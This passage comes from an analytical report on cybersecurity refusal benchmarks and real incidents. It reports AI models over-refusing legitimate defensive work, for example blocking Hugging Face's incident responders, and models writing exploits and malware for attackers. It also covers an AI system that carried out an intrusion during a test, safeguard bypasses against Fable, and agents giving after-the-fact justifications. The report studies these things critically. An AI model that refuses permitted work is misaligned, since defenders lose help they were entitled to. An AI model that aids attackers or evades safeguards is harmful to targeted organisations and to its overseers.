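*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime with 500 harmless prompts on similar subjects. The team excluded offensive cyber operations because it lacked an objective threshold for risk or could not separate dual-use performance. CyberDualEval's experts faced the same difficulties when they tried to agree on scores.

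For each adversarial prompt, an expert wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contained harmful details. The risk score is the average percentage of these questions that judging models answered "yes", so it measures both whether a model complied and how much harmful content it supplied. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Fortress*, gives both scores for older models.

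| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

The trade-off varies across these four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts as o3, but its risk score was only 3 points lower. The harmless prompts are easier to distinguish from harmful ones than CyberDualEval's safe proofs of concept are. A request for the history of a robbery is clearly different from a request to plan one, whereas a crash demonstration and an exploit can involve the same line of code. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a follow-up, tests newer models such as GPT-5.2 and gives more weight to severe harms.

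FORTRESS scores can also depend on the standing instructions a product gives the model. In a developer's own tests, reported in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), its product's instructions raised the model's safety score from 58.4 to 67.0. With those instructions, the model scored 96.4 for helpfulness on harmless prompts. Testing the model without them would have understated the product's safety.

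Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, compared 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). On one set of prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did worse on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. One model can therefore make fewer of both errors than another, but this doesn't show that a developer could reduce one error in a given model without increasing the other. The measured rates of harmful compliance also varied considerably depending on which model judged the answers, and the prompts were about general safety, not code.

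In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that combines four public tests with a new adversarial one. A combined index makes products easier to compare, but two models can reach the same total by making opposite errors.

Two other tests concern cybersecurity. In one, Jones and colleagues gave eight models tasks on harmless practice pages that carried the web addresses of real organisations, and then tasks on realistic pages for critical infrastructure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every task on the harmless pages. On the realistic pages, where the framework calls for refusal, six of the eight models refused at most 5% of tasks. Sonnet 4.5 refused none, so its refusal quality across the two groups would be −1, the worst possible score. The result shows that a model can refuse often without refusing any of the tasks it should,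 though ordinary requests would probably produce fewer such errors because the researchers designed these tasks to have misleading superficial cues.

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used real questions from a security forum, which three experts sorted into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. For example, a question about getting around a login limit counted as high-risk even though the person said the website was their own. The researchers gave eight models the same number of questions from each group, 25 per model, for 200 responses per group. The models answered fully in 199 of the benign cases, 144 of the ambiguous ones and 102 of the high-risk ones. If partial answers count as refusals, the refusal quality for the benign and high-risk groups is 0.485.

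Partial answers, which CyberDualEval can't show, were more common than refusals. In a larger set of 400 responses to ambiguous questions, 301 were full answers, 76 were partial answers, and nine were refusals. Provider filters blocked the other 14.

Both tests included GPT-5.6 Sol. Provider filters blocked about 75% of CyberDualEval's requests, and the model itself refused none. On 75 of the forum questions, filters blocked 19 answers and the model refused one, a total of 27%. The forum users wanted explanations and advice, while two thirds of CyberDualEval's requests are for an agent to build something that works against a named flaw. A developer could therefore report a low refusal rate for security questions while its product refuses most requests for security code.

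## Tests of stated profession and authorisation

Security professionals who ask for code often mention their job or say that a client has approved the work. A chat model can't check these statements of job, purpose or authorisation, which this report calls professional framing. By the Bayes arithmetic given earlier, professional framing should make a model more willing to help only if honest users offer it more often than attackers do. In the experiments so far, it has occasionally got users more code, but more often it has made no difference or led to more refusals.

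### Adding a context to CyberDualEval's requests

Saebo and colleagues repeated part of CyberDualEval with a short introduction before each request, leaving the request itself unchanged. They introduced the user as a student doing coursework, a member of the software's own security team, or a penetration tester with written authorisation. In a fourth version, they told the model that it was taking a benchmark.

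The tests used 50 of the 430 tasks, spread almost evenly over the four danger levels. With the main cutoff between safe and risky set between levels 2 and 3, these tasks contain 73 safe requests (50 analyses and 23 proofs of concept) and 77 risky ones (27 proofs of concept and 50 exploits).

The paper describes the experiment twice, once with five models and once with four. Claude Opus 4.8 appears only in the five-model version, so its result is less certain than the others.

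The introductions barely affected three models: GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and, if it belongs in the experiment, Opus 4.8. The refusal rates of GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek had little room to change, since one model already refused every proof of concept and exploit and the other refused almost nothing. Opus 4.8's refusal rate could have risen or fallen.

| Model | Measure | No introduction | With an introduction |
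|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Risky requests refused | 54.5% (42 of 77) | 20.8% to 50.6% (16 to 39) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Safe requests answered | 53.4% (39 of 73) | 37.0% to 50.7% (27 to 37) |

GPT-5.6 Terra helped with 3 to 26 more of the risky requests, depending on the introduction. With the same introductions, Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but answered 2 to 12 fewer of the safe ones. The coursework introduction, which claims no profession, had the largest effect on both models, lowering refusal quality by 0.34 for Terra and 0.16 for Opus 5.5.

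Saebo and colleagues ran each combination once. A difference of two or three requests could easily disappear in a second run. Differences of 12 and 26 are harder to attribute to chance, but single runs can't show how much these products vary between runs.

The introductions also differ in more than the claimed role. Most describe a test environment and include a reminder about the submission format, and the benchmark introduction includes a request for the model's best effort. Any of these details could have caused the change. An introduction of similar length with no information about the user or the purpose would have helped to separate their effects.

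It is also unclear whether the models themselves reacted to the introductions. Without an introduction, 43 of Terra's 44 refusals on these tasks came from the provider's filter, and at least 41 of those 43 concerned risky requests. With the coursework introduction, only 16 refusals of risky requests remained, so the filter must have stopped at least 25 fewer. The introduction may have affected the filter directly, or the model may have worked in a way that no longer triggered it. Saebo and colleagues don't separate filter stops from the model's own refusals in the runs with introductions, so the result can't show that Terra believed its users.

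Whether Terra's extra help was a mistake depends on how much weight a user's claim of profession or authorisation deserves. CyberDualEval's scoring gives such claims no weight, so a model scores best by ignoring the introductions. Someone who thinks written authorisation should count would see some of Terra's extra answers as an improvement, at least if the authorisation were real. The paper calls the introductions "realistic user contexts" in the main text and "prefix jailbreaks" in an appendix.

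### Refusals at a student defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* examines requests from real defenders. In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, American student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the competition. The study used three models from 2024.

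The models refused 291 of the requests (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening systems against attack, 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and none for log analysis.

The researchers then compared prompts with and without a statement of authorisation, such as a mention of the competition or the defending team. They also searched for an attack vocabulary of 11 words, including "exploit" and "payload". The group sizes below are estimates based on the published rates and the total number of refusals.

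| Prompts | Refused | Approximate size of group |
|---|---|---|
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% | 125 |
| Without one | 11.6% | 2,265 |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% | 118 |
| Without it | 11.2% | 2,272 |
| With attack vocabulary and a statement | 50.0% | 10 |
| With attack vocabulary but no statement | 28.7% | 108 |

The 50.0% rate that *Defensive Refusal Bias* calls "particularly striking" seems to come from five refusals among ten prompts. The 95% confidence interval for five out of ten is 19% to 81%, which includes the 28.7% rate for prompts without a statement. The overall difference between 21.8% and 11.6% is based on more data and is statistically significant.

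Even so, the comparison is between different prompts. A student who wants a tool for guessing passwords has more reason to mention the competition than one who wants help with a firewall rule. The sensitivity of the request could then explain both why the student mentions the competition and why the model refuses.

Another problem is that some prompts in the authorisation group may contain no claim of authorisation. The keyword search used to label them also counted phrases such as "our network" and the single word "defender". That word would match Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, which students securing Windows machines would often have reason to mention.

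The refusal labels have a similar weakness. A phrase search counted a response as a refusal if it warned about misuse, and the words "could be used for" were enough. A response that gave the student everything they needed but added a warning could therefore count as a refusal. If mentioning authorisation tends to prompt such warnings, it would raise the measured refusal rate without reducing the help the student received.

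Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The phrase search had marked 50% of them as refusals, and the human majority marked 35%. The paper concludes that its refusal rates are upper bounds. But only about 12% of a random sample should have been flagged, so the sample, which the paper describes as random, probably included extra flagged responses. If the researchers took half from each group, the published agreement of 80% implies that 65 of the 100 flagged responses were real refusals and that the search missed 5 refusals among the other 100. Applying those error rates to the whole dataset leaves the overall refusal rate at about 12% but narrows the gap between prompts with and without a statement to roughly 18% against 12%, assuming that the search made the same errors in both groups.

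To test whether the statement of authorisation caused refusals, the researchers had a language model rewrite prompts without it. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, the paper says that they rewrote *refused* prompts, and a model may refuse a borderline prompt the first time and answer it the second, even with identical wording. If the researchers resubmitted only the refused prompts, the rate could fall but not rise, an example of regression to the mean.

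The reported drop equals about 10 of 27 refused prompts being answered on the second attempt. Some of them might have been answered without any rewriting. The researchers could have measured this by resubmitting the original prompts or by rewording them while keeping the statement. In the published example, the rewriting also changed the stated purpose and left in a reference to a contest, so it didn't isolate the effect of authorisation.

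In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post about the study, first author Campbell (2026) says the team had expected authorisation to help. The paper offers two explanations for the opposite result. A justification may confirm to the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often make false claims of authorisation. The second explanation fits Xue and colleagues' evidence that models learn to refuse requests containing wording that accompanies harmful requests in training. Nobody has checked how often such claims appeared in the training data of these three models.

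Campbell also reports that models seemed slightly more willing when students described damage already under way, but he gives no figures. In his post, he calls the 12.2% "outright refusal", but the paper's figure also includes deflections and vague, generic answers.

The study's other evidence about causes comes from classifiers trained to predict refusals. A classifier that used embeddings, which represent a prompt's meaning as numbers, scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used only attack vocabulary and authorisation scored 0.572. The paper's interpretation is that models react more to a prompt's overall similarity to harmful material than to particular words. That may be right, but the second classifier also scored low because about nine in ten prompts contained neither signal, so it could not tell those prompts apart.

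Authorisation statements can explain at most about 27 of the 291 refusals, because only that many followed one. The models also refused more than 260 requests from defenders who hadn't made such a statement.

### When the request reveals a bad purpose

Users can also reveal a malicious purpose. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 requests for small technical tasks that an attacker might bring to a chat assistant. Each request had two versions, one that stated the malicious aim and one phrased as an ordinary technical question.

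| Model | Complied when the aim was stated | Complied with the neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 90% |

Results varied little across five runs of each test, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. The wording is a more serious complication, because the neutral versions included technical details that the others lacked, such as the operating system or programming language. Some also presented the user as a system administrator. The gaps therefore reflect the combined effect of hiding the aim, adding detail and sometimes claiming a role.

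The stated aim affected the models' responses somewhat, but they still helped with roughly two thirds or more of the requests that revealed it. They complied much less often with the blunter requests in two public test sets. On a sample from CyberSecEval's second release, for example, compliance ranged from 45% to 60%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that refusals can't prevent this kind of misuse, because many of the neutral requests are dual-use and refusing them would often be excessive.

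Compliance rates also overstate how much an attacker would gain, because the models' answers to the neutral requests were correct only 33% to 55% of the time. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones would probably make fewer technical mistakes.

A model has good reason to react more strongly to an admission of bad intent than to a claim of good intent. An honest user has almost no reason to confess to an attack, so a confession is strong evidence, whereas an attacker can easily claim to be authorised. But an attacker who knows this will leave out the bad purpose, and the model then receives only the neutral request.

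### Claimed roles in law and medicine

Experiments outside security have better isolated the effect of a claimed role. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small open-weight models on 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, about subjects such as violence and illegal activity. They submitted each prompt in three ways, first alone, then with a statement that the user was a defence lawyer, and then with a statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. They also tested the supreme court role in French and German. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

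| Model | English, no role | English, lawyer | English, supreme court | French, no role | French, supreme court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 | 11.1 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7 | 15.2 | 21.8 | 6.3 | 12.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6 | 14.3 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Both roles clearly increased refusals by Llama, Gemma and Apertus, an open Swiss model. Qwen hardly ever refused, with or without a role. The paper's abstract gives increases of 2 to 20 times, but the combined English refusal rates for the three responsive models rose by only 1.4 to 2.6 times. The largest combined increase, about 18 times, was in Apertus's French refusals. In German, the same role raised that model's refusals only from 1.9% to 3.5%.

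Each prompt appears with and without the role, so the difficulty of the request can't explain the difference, though it might in the competition study. The researchers also set the models to always give the most likely response, which removes most of the variation that causes regression to the mean. They ran the models on their own hardware without a provider's filter, so the refusals came from the models themselves.

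Kucherenko and colleagues repeated the test on 1,652 passages from Swiss criminal judgments and asked the models to extract the key information. With the supreme court role, Llama's refusal rate on the English versions rose from 18.8% to 69.0%. This matters for honest users because the role suits the work and the documents were already public. Gemma and Qwen refused almost none of the passages in any condition.

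Different wordings of the same legal roles also increased refusals in a smaller check on one topic. But the experiment did not test an unrelated occupation, such as gardener or pilot, for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the claim of legal authority caused the increase or whether any personal introduction before a sensitive request would have the same effect.

Medical questions produced a different pattern. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on mental health cases written from the point of view of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. Across 35,055 responses, models recommended consulting a professional 95% of the time for caregivers and patients, but only 66% of the time for clinicians. This difference appeared in all 41 models. Statements that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice were also less common for clinicians, at 6% compared with 14% for caregivers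 and patients.

So models can accept a claimed profession without question and become less cautious. Here the change is mostly sensible, since a psychiatrist doesn't need advice to seek psychiatric help. It would be less welcome if someone falsely claimed to be a clinician to get advice about medication. *Curbside Chatbots* measured what the answers contained, whereas the legal study measured whether the models answered, so a claimed role might make a model both more likely to refuse and less cautious when it answers.

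A user who claims to be a penetration tester might get a more operational program than someone who makes the same request without the claim. Neither CyberDualEval nor the competition study graded how dangerous the answers were, so the effect of professional framing on surplus operational code remains untested.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. The competition and legal studies used only harmless requests, so they can't show whether a claim also gets attackers more help. The models also answered most of these requests without a claim. If a model refuses 5.6% of prompts when no role is stated, a claim can lower that rate by at most 5.6 percentage points but could raise it by more than 90. CyberDualEval can detect both refusals of harmless requests and help given to attackers, and it found one product making more of both errors.

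How users access a model may affect refusals as much as the model itself. *RefusalBench*, a biology test, found that 99.8% of the strictest refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, which it attributes to the access path rather than to the models' own case-by-case reasoning. A user's claim about their profession or authorisation might therefore change a filter's decision on one service but have no effect when they access the same model another way.

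Differences in training could also explain some of the variation. The competition models date from 2024, the legal study used models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and CyberDualEval used large models from 2026 working as agents. A developer that trains a model to refuse malicious requests disguised as authorised tests might teach it to distrust any mention of authorisation. Another developer might reward answers that suit the user's stated job. Either approach would fit some of these results, but none of the studies varied the training.

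Jones and colleagues asked agents why they had agreed to plan security assessments of real websites. The agents most often cited the permission and limits stated in the request, but 69% of the explanations also cited a defensive purpose, which was not in the request. The agents may have constructed a justification afterwards, so their answers are weak evidence that the stated permission caused them to comply.

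The same paper gives examples of models recognising that they cannot verify a claim. Claude Code refused to test a Wikipedia login page for a user who claimed to be one of the site's security engineers, saying it could not confirm the authorisation. When asked why it had complied with other requests, Claude Opus 4.5 apologised and asked for documents proving that the user had permission. Jones and colleagues point out that an attacker could easily forge such documents.

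## Reports from real use

Researchers wrote most of the requests in the tests described so far. Records of real use contain requests that people made for their own purposes, including attacks and emergencies that would be hard to stage. But someone chose which events to record or publish, so the records rarely show how often a model complied or refused.

### Refusals in ordinary coding chats

WildChat, which supplied some of Olmo 3's training examples, is a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) started with 837,989 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 and studied the 82,843 in which ChatGPT produced code. They searched for stock refusal phrases, grouped the refusals by wording, and looked for cases where the model refused but supplied code after the user wrote again.

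| Wording of the refusal | Conversations | Code followed later |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot" or similar | 1,085 | 26 |
| Apology | 533 | 25 |
| Mention of illegality | 152 | 40 |
| Security reason | 41 | 0 |
| Mention of malware | 34 | 7 |
| Mention of a policy violation | 14 | 14 |

Assuming no conversation was counted in two groups, there were 1,859 refusals, and code followed 112 of them (6.0%). Most had no clear connection to security. The largest group includes requests that were too big or too vague, such as one for a complete banking system. Some of the apologies concerned cheating on schoolwork.

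The figure of 112 is probably too low, because nobody checked most of the conversations by hand. Two researchers read all 241 conversations in the four smallest groups and found later code in 61 (25%). In the two largest groups, they read only the 128 of 1,618 conversations that GPT-4o-mini had picked out as likely cases, and confirmed 51.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted any code that followed an explicit refusal as "refusal circumvention", so their count could include users who dropped the objectionable part of a request and then got harmless help. Measuring over-compliance would require comparing the later code with the original request and judging whether the model should have supplied that code.

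It is also unclear which models refused. The paper attributes the refusals to a replication in which five newer models received old requests that ChatGPT had originally answered with code. But the replication used only each user's opening message, so the later messages must have come from the original logs. Neither source can be used to estimate an ordinary refusal rate, because the replication used only requests that had once produced code and the logs include only conversations that contain code. Both therefore omit users who left without getting any code after a refusal.

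In the replication, models from the Canadian company Cohere refused most often and Alibaba's Qwen least often. Khanmohammadi and colleagues take this as a sign of Cohere's "stronger ethical alignment". (Cohere gave them about $1,000 of free usage but had no role in the study.) Over-refusal would explain the result equally well, since the requests came from ordinary coding chats. Some versions of the requests also included a statement that the code had a security issue, which may have prompted some refusals.

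The logs contain little security work. The researchers' classifier labelled 21 opening messages as secure coding and 8,017 as code generation. A model could therefore refuse every security request and still have a very low refusal rate across all coding chats.

### Attacks that Anthropic found

Misuse reports from AI developers can show that a model helped with a real attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The tool automated the search for targets, collected login details and broke into networks.

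The same report describes a criminal who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy. Anthropic believes the seller could not have written or repaired the main components, such as the encryption, without Claude. If so, Claude's help did much more harm than a refusal would have, unless the seller could have got the same code from another model. Anthropic can't tell from its logs whether that was possible, because they show only what people do with Claude.

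The best-known case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Claude researched flaws in the targets' systems, wrote exploit code and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details or presenting public information as secret.

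The operators presented their work as defensive testing. This confirms that attackers use professional framing, as the theory predicts, and that a model may then help them. It does not show that the framing caused the help, because nobody has compared Claude's responses to the same requests with and without the framing. In the controlled tests, such framing more often made no difference or led to more refusals.

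Successful misuse is still better evidence about a model's own behaviour than a blocked request, because a request succeeds only if both the filter and the model let it through. Claude must therefore have complied with enough of GTG-1002's requests to keep the campaign going. We can't tell from this case whether it complied because of helpfulness training, too little refusal training or a failure to recognise the attack.

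Anthropic responded by banning the accounts, notifying affected organisations and developing better classifiers. It argued that it continues to release models that can be misused this way because defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the campaign.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Single cases may be unusual, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to the attack techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that CyberSecEval also uses.

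Help with code was the most common use. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop attack capabilities, and 560 of those worked on malware. About 65% used it to disguise files or information. Only 54 accounts used it for lateral movement, or going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Four fifths of the accounts used Claude Code.

Guru and colleagues counted techniques per account, not requests that Claude accepted or refused, so their figures don't show whether Claude usually helps people who ask for malware. Even if all 560 accounts received working code, the success rate would be 56% if 1,000 accounts had asked for malware, but only 0.56% if 100,000 had.

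The sample also overrepresents successful attackers. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and someone who gave up after an early refusal would have left little to analyse. Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators also had to detect each account first. Attackers whose requests looked like routine security work would have been harder to detect, so the sample probably underrepresents the plausibly legitimate requests that are hardest to judge.

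The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise. They also saw a shift from building tools towards working inside networks, with 12% fewer observations of capability development in the second half.

Guru and colleagues' risk score adds three components: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional formulas multiply such components, so the total is zero if any one of them is zero. The researchers give the hypothetical example of a beginner who accidentally gets a coding agent to produce an exploit that can spread by itself. A multiplied score would be zero because the beginner has no malicious intent, but their score still counts the model's contribution. It is therefore one of the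 few measures that could register surplus operational code given to an honest user, although the researchers don't report how often that happened.

Anthropic now blocks prohibited activity such as ransomware development as requests arrive, and it sends users with riskier dual-use work through a verification programme.

### Attackers who also do security work

Some of Anthropic's newer cases involve users who are neither clearly honest nor clearly malicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, GTG-10007, used Claude to search for flaws in security products and to write exploits, which the group tested on its own copies of the software. In a single month, one of its automated workflows identified more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment.

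Up to that point, the work resembles ordinary vulnerability research, but the group also tried to exploit the same kinds of equipment at government organisations in several countries. Two of its operators were computing students at a Chinese university. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. A claim to work in security could therefore have been partly true and still been weak evidence of what the code was for.

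Another attacker, whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group, claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies they had broken into and extorted. The earlier formula for when to comply divides users into honest and malicious. This attacker may have been both, so even a reliable record of honest work would not have ruled out an attack.

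Anthropic says these cases are among the most notable it has found and aren't typical misuse. The operators used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and it cites safeguards that greatly reduce what those models will do for an attacker. The safeguards may well have helped, but attackers also had far more time and opportunity to misuse the older models. Fable became public only in June 2026, six months into the period, and Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations.

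### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

The most detailed account of defenders losing access to a model during an attack comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of its infrastructure. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted AI agents to work out what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing the attacker's commands and exploit code. The company concluded that the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker".

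Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running it there also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face did not initially name the commercial models. Fortune (2026) later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", so they may have done some of it. Neither account gives the number of requests that went through or distinguishes filter blocks from refusals by the models, although Hugging Face's description of blocked requests suggests that filters stopped them.

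The case is strong evidence of over-refusal because the company was investigating a real attack on its own systems. Its staff needed existing attack code explained, not new attack code written. In the student competition study, three models from 2024 refused no requests for log analysis. The refusals Hugging Face received may be due to the large amounts of live attack material in its logs, or to stricter filters in the newer products.

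GLM-5.2's success does not show that its training balanced helpfulness and refusal better, because Hugging Face ran it without a provider's filter, and a model that answered everything would have been just as useful in this emergency. Its successor, GLM 5.3, answered every exploit request in CyberDualEval, so the compliance that helped these defenders could equally help an attacker.

Hugging Face pointed out that its own staff had to obey a usage policy while its attacker did not, though it didn't yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried out the intrusion during a test. The attack therefore provides little evidence about whether criminals can easily replace a commercial model with an open one, but the restrictions on the defenders had the same effect whoever the attacker was.

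The company said the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that it was sharing its experience with the providers. It advised other defenders to test a model they can run themselves before an emergency.

### Talos and the cost of a refusal

Talos, Cisco's security research group, drew a broader conclusion from the same incident. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as decoding disguised malware or explaining an exploit. The analyst then has to do the work by hand while the attack continues.

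Bianco argues that this penalty used to be worth accepting because the commercial models were much better than the alternatives. He thinks open-weight models have since closed most of that gap, while the newest commercial models have become more restrictive. If he is right, strict filters now burden honest users more relative to what those users get, and they prevent less harm because an attacker can switch to an open model that is nearly as good.

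The same improvement reduces the harm of over-refusal to defenders who can switch. Bianco says most organisations can't switch as quickly as Hugging Face, which works with open-weight models every day. Over-refusal may therefore mainly hurt smaller security teams, while well-equipped defenders and attackers both find other tools.

Bianco says the change of model delayed the response, whereas Hugging Face reported no delay and emphasised how fast the analysis was. Some delay is likely, since the staff had to abandon one approach and set up another, but its length is unknown. Bianco's article makes an argument about the same case of blocked responders, so it isn't independent evidence of how common such cases are.

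### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Complaints about refusals of milder requests had appeared a month earlier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted public version of Mythos, on 9 June 2026. The next day, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported that security professionals were complaining online. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said Fable rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher said that just asking for a code review triggered the safeguards.

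Matt Suiche, of the security startup Tolmo, had the same problem with requests for secure code. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the article, reports that he suspected the safeguards reacted to keywords. This would resemble the refusal triggers in Xue and colleagues' training experiments, but in a filter instead of a model. A few users' impressions can't establish how the filter worked, since a classifier that judged a request's general subject might have looked the same to them.

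When a request was flagged, Fable paused the chat, displayed a notice, and could hand the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The complaints don't show how often Opus 4.8 then gave a satisfactory answer. The fallback may have been a minor nuisance for someone who wanted a routine code review, but someone working on a difficult flaw could have lost their reason for using Fable.

Suiche nevertheless defended strict limits at launch. Franceschi-Bicchierai quotes him as saying that it is better to catch too many people at first and relax the limits later. This is reasonable if early misuse could do lasting damage and the developer loosens the filter once it has better data. In the meantime, some honest users will be blocked because the developer does not yet know how strict the filter needs to be.

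Anthropic did not immediately respond to the reporter's request for comment. In its notice to users, however, the company admitted that the safeguards sometimes flag safe content, according to a Reddit complaint in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*.

### One proof of concept, two judgments

Within a week of its release, Fable also faced criticism for being too permissive. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to write proofs of concept. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation.

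Amazon and Moussouris disagreed about the same output. CyberDualEval's experts had similar trouble with individual tasks, but the stakes were much higher here because the finding led to US export controls on the model. Outsiders can't tell who was right without knowing which flaws the proofs of concept demonstrated.

Anthropic held that no provider can yet make a model perfectly resistant to such techniques, so it tries to make them narrow or hard to find. Fable returned at the start of July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the classifier also blocks.

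Moussouris argued later that month against "trigger-happy guardrails" that block defenders and waste computing power. She reasoned that flaws remain whether or not a model is allowed to find them, so restrictions leave more for adversaries to use. This is a good argument for helping people find and repair flaws, but a weaker one for providing exploits against software that users have been slow to update, because attackers may be able to act before those users install the fix.

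### Counting the requests that worked

Complaints about over-refusal usually omit the total number of requests, the opposite gap to the one in misuse reports. Thirty blocked requests in a week would be a serious problem for a security team that made 50 requests, but a minor one for a team that made 5,000. People also rarely post about a code review that went smoothly, and a well-known researcher's complaint can attract more attention than hundreds of similar experiences. The number of posts is therefore a poor measure of the over-refusal rate, although the posts can reveal kinds of failure that a benchmark has missed.

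A survey could help if it asked a random sample of security professionals to record every request they made over a fixed period, including those that worked. No such survey seems to be public. Asking people whether a model has ever refused them would be much less useful, because heavy users have more chances to be refused and everyone is more likely to remember frustrating refusals.

Bianco recommends that organisations monitor refusal rates themselves. Refusal rates alone would show only how much refusals frustrate users, so the logs would also have to record whether a filter, the model or a fallback produced each response, and whether the user eventually got the help. Security teams could also resubmit blocked requests to the same model through a service with different filters. If the model then answered, retraining it to be more helpful would not fix the problem.

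## Written policies and developers' own test results

Whether a model has complied too readily depends on what its developer wanted it to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Irregular, the AI security company behind Linder and colleagues' framework, has proposed a way to write such rules for cybersecurity.

### OpenAI's general rules

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes the behavior OpenAI wants from its models. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's "root" rules rank highest, and users cannot override them, whatever reason they give. The root rules include those on ambiguous requests, hazardous information and illicit behavior.

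The Spec tells models to presume good faith. If a request has both an acceptable and an unacceptable reading, the model should assume the acceptable one. It should never decide whether to refuse by asking about a user's intentions.

This presumption ends when a user reveals an illicit purpose. In one of the Spec's examples, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but refuse someone who wants help building the bomb. The answer is the same in both cases, but OpenAI considers helping the second user an implicit endorsement of the plan.

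Even when a user asks in good faith, models shouldn't give detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities. If information has both legitimate and harmful uses, they should provide neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions that could increase the risk. Research and educational purposes are not exceptions.

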